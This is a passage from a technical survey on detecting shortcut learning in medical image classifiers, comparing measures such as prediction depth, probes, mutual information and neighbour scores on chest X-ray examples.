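Later work confirmed that shortcuts leave traces inside the network, but not always in its early layers. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024) combined prediction depth with a measure of the difference between two distributions to find the layers where a shortcut appears. Visually complex shortcuts appeared deeper in the network. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that the researchers added all these shortcuts artificially and that the method needs a shortcut-free dataset for comparison.

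In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) attached linear probes to the layers of networks trained on chest X-rays with and without an artificial shortcut. The probes became overconfident in the earliest layers when the shortcut was faint noise across the whole image, but mainly in later layers when it was a small square. Checking only the early layers could therefore miss a local shortcut.

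Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a similar pattern with real shortcuts. They attached 17 probes to the image encoder of MedCLIP, a medical model trained on images and text. Patterns consistent with chest drains appeared in later layers, and patterns consistent with scanner noise appeared earlier. This fits poorly with the early peaks that Murali and colleagues linked to drains, but other artefacts highlighted in the heat maps from Murali and colleagues may have caused some of those peaks.

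The layers that a shortcut affects also depend on which examples contain it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, added patches to small photographs and found that the patches affected deeper layers more when every image of a class had one than when only some did.

### Mutual information during training

Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, proposed tracking how much information the representation Z contains about the input X. They expected a shortcut to reduce this information, because a network that relies on only one simple cue can discard the rest of the image.

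This quantity is hard to measure in an ordinary network. If a fixed network gives each of N equally likely images a different representation, the mutual information is log₂N bits, however the representations are arranged. Adnan and colleagues therefore used the theory of infinitely wide networks with random starting weights, which let them calculate an upper bound on the mutual information.

In one experiment, networks were trained to separate odd digits from even ones, with a white patch on every even digit. Mutual information rose at first and then fell sharply. At about the same time, the loss on digits without the patch began to rise. When only some of the even digits had the patch, mutual information did not fall much during training, though it settled at a lower level the more often the patch appeared.

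They also tried photographs of faces in which all the men had black hair and all the women had blonde hair. Mutual information settled at a lower level than in data without this shortcut. Murali and colleagues later criticised the method for being limited to infinitely wide networks, and chose prediction depth partly for that reason.

A more basic problem is that a network can compress its input whether it learns the correct rule or a shortcut. A network that reduced every digit to "odd" or "even" would keep at most one bit, and so would one that recorded only whether the patch was present. Low mutual information is therefore consistent with either rule.

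A recent measure for use during training avoids the need for infinite width. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles*, studied image generators that learn by removing noise. They made several altered versions of each image and divided its representation into an average and the remaining differences between versions. If λ is the ratio of variation between the averages to variation in the differences along one direction, their measure is

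ICR = 1 / (1 + the mean of λ over all directions).

A mean λ of 9 gives an ICR of 0.1, and a mean of 1 gives 0.5. When training data were scarce, ICR fell and then rose again as the model began to memorise individual images. But like LiDAR, ICR would count information about which scanner was used as stable content.

### Which measure finds which fault

The next table compares eight measures on five faults. "Detects" means the reading gets worse when the fault is present. "Blind" means the reading stays the same or improves. "False alarms" means the measure responds to the fault but can give the same reading for a harmless model. Ordinary accuracy has no column because it detects none of the five faults.

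The shifted test uses data in which the confounder is balanced or, for leaks, data from sources kept entirely out of training. The neighbour score can be a robustness index or a pair of silhouette scores. "New head" means a linear head trained on balanced data with the encoder frozen. "Factor scores" means disentanglement (D), completeness (C), informativeness (I) and the mutual information gap (MIG).

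| Fault | Shifted test | Effective rank | Neighbour score | New head | Factor scores | Probe cosine | Prediction depth | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse within classes | Blind | False alarms | Blind | Detects | Detects | Blind | Blind | False alarms |
| Space organised by the confounder | Blind | Blind | Detects | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind |
| Task and shortcut aligned | Detects | Blind | Detects | Detects | False alarms | False alarms | False alarms | False alarms |
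| Leaked test set | Detects | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | False alarms | Blind |
| Fractured regularity | Blind | Blind | Blind | Blind | False alarms | Blind | Blind | Blind |

The encoder that maps all cows to one point and all camels to another has collapsed, yet it passes any shifted test and has a class silhouette of 1, the best possible. A new head reveals the fault only if its task needs the lost information, such as the animal's age. Informativeness also falls if age is on the list of factors. Effective rank and mutual information are low, but they would be equally low for a classifier whose task never required the age. Effective rank can even miss a nearly complete collapse, as the SADL results showed. Prediction depth and the probe cosine do not depend on what other information the representation has kept.

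Only the neighbour score reveals the second fault, in which the representation is (3 × scanner, disease) and the head uses only the disease. The head answers correctly on every test. Effective rank and the factor scores would be the same if disease and scanner swapped places, and the probe cosine is 0. Mutual information does not change under an invertible transformation of the points. Prediction depth records when the k-NN answers stop changing but does not show why the neighbours are close together.

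But the neighbour score detects only confounders that have a large effect on distances. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, examined Chroma-VAE, a method that tries to separate the shortcut from the core features and then applies k-NN to the core features. Its robustness largely disappeared when they replaced k-NN with logistic regression or a small neural network, because the method had shrunk the shortcut without removing it. Similarly, the representation (disease, 0.1 × scanner) has silhouettes of 0.90 for disease and −0.45 for scanner, but a linear probe can still identify the scanner perfectly.

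In the third case, the representation is the single number disease + 2 × scanner. The four scans have the values 3, 1, −1 and −3, with the disease alternating between present and absent. A head that uses the sign predicts the scanner, so it scores 50% on a balanced test, and no linear head can score more than 75%. The silhouettes are −0.25 for disease and 0.47 for scanner. D is 0 and the probe cosine is 1, their worst values, but a harmless rotation also has a D of 0 and a harmless slant has a cosine of 0.98. Prediction depth and mutual information can both be low when the shortcut is easy, as in the experiments above, but they can also be low when the task is easy or the rule is correct.

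Measures of the representation cannot replace the shifted test here. A probe may find a cue in a layer that has no effect on the answer, and a cue may affect the answer before a linear probe can find it, as *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes, citing earlier work.

A leaked test set is a fault in the evaluation, so it does not affect most measures of the encoder. A new head can exploit the leak if it uses the same split. Unless the calculation excludes copies from the same source, as PathoROB does for slides, the leak can also improve a neighbour score, because those copies have the same label. An exact copy is the nearest neighbour in every layer, so with k = 1 it gives a prediction depth of 1, as a very easy task might. The direct remedy is to hold out whole flows, patients or sources.

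Fracture is the hardest of the five to detect. Completeness and MIG fall when several coordinates encode the same factor, as in the last row of the earlier table, but they also fall when two coordinates encode an angle as its sine and cosine, which is harmless. The two networks that compute |x| give the same answers on every test. Training a new head may not reveal the fracture either, because the head can combine the fractured network's two neurons. Effective rank may rise because the fractured network uses more directions. Training on one side of zero and testing on the other would reveal the difference, but only someone who already suspects the symmetry would think to do this.

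### One model, five readings

A hypothetical model detects pneumonia in X-rays from two hospitals. Its encoder represents each image as (3 × hospital, disease), where hospital and disease are each 1 or −1. Its head adds the two numbers, so the total always has the same sign as the hospital value. In the ordinary test set, the hospital and disease values match in 95% of images.

The next table compares this model, A, with two others that give identical answers. Model B's encoder retains no information about the disease. Model C's encoder gives the disease more weight than the hospital, but its head uses only the hospital. The last four readings use a balanced test set with one X-ray for each combination. The neighbour score is the PathoROB index, calculated from the nearest neighbour that the index counts.

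| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | (3 × hospital, disease) | (3 × hospital, 0) | (3 × disease, hospital) |
| Head weights | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary accuracy | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the shifted test | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Effective rank | 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Neighbour score | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy of a new head | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Model A's ordinary accuracy does not reveal a problem. The drop to 50% on the shifted test shows that the model relies on hospital information, but not whether the problem lies in the encoder or the head. Collapse is unlikely, since the effective rank is 1.75 out of a possible 2. The neighbour score of 0 shows that the hospital dominates the distances, and the result with the new head shows that the encoder has kept information about the disease.

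Model A therefore has faults in both its head and its representation. A new head would correct its diagnoses, but a search for similar X-rays would still return images from the same hospital with the opposite diagnosis. Fixing the search requires rescaling the representation or training it further. Model B needs a better encoder, and Model C needs only a new head.

Only the neighbour score distinguishes A from C. Both the new head and effective rank distinguish A from B, but effective rank would not if B's encoder had used the empty direction to encode something irrelevant, such as the patient's age. Real measurements would be less clear-cut.

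### When nobody has named the confounder

Most of these readings need hospital labels to build the balanced test, calculate the neighbour score or train the new head on balanced data. Effective rank does not need the labels, but it is the same for A and C. Prediction depth may give a warning if the cue is easy, but it does not identify the cue.

Some methods search for shortcuts that researchers have not already identified. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) looks for features shared by items that belong to different classes but receive the same prediction, so it needs a model that makes some mistakes. If the hospital matched the disease in every available X-ray, Model A would make no mistakes, and the method would have nothing to compare.

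Pal and colleagues' method, SITAR, does not need exceptions. It treats the coordinates that correlate most strongly with the label as likely shortcuts and adds noise to them during training, which makes the classifier less sensitive to them. This assumes that shortcuts correlate with the label more strongly than core features do, so SITAR would also treat a very reliable core feature as a likely shortcut. In Model A's case, if both coordinates matched the label perfectly in the training data, their correlations would be equal and could not be used to identify the hospital coordinate.

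Holding out whole hospitals can reveal a problem even when nobody knows which cue caused it, but only if the cue works differently at the new hospital. Chest drains might accompany treated pneumothorax everywhere. With the AUCs that Murali and colleagues measured, a hospital where 80% of patients with the disease had drains would have an overall AUC of 0.90. A held-out hospital with the same share could have the same overall AUC, which would hide the AUC of 0.74 for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Murali and colleagues could measure the difference between treated and untreated patients because they had labelled the drains.
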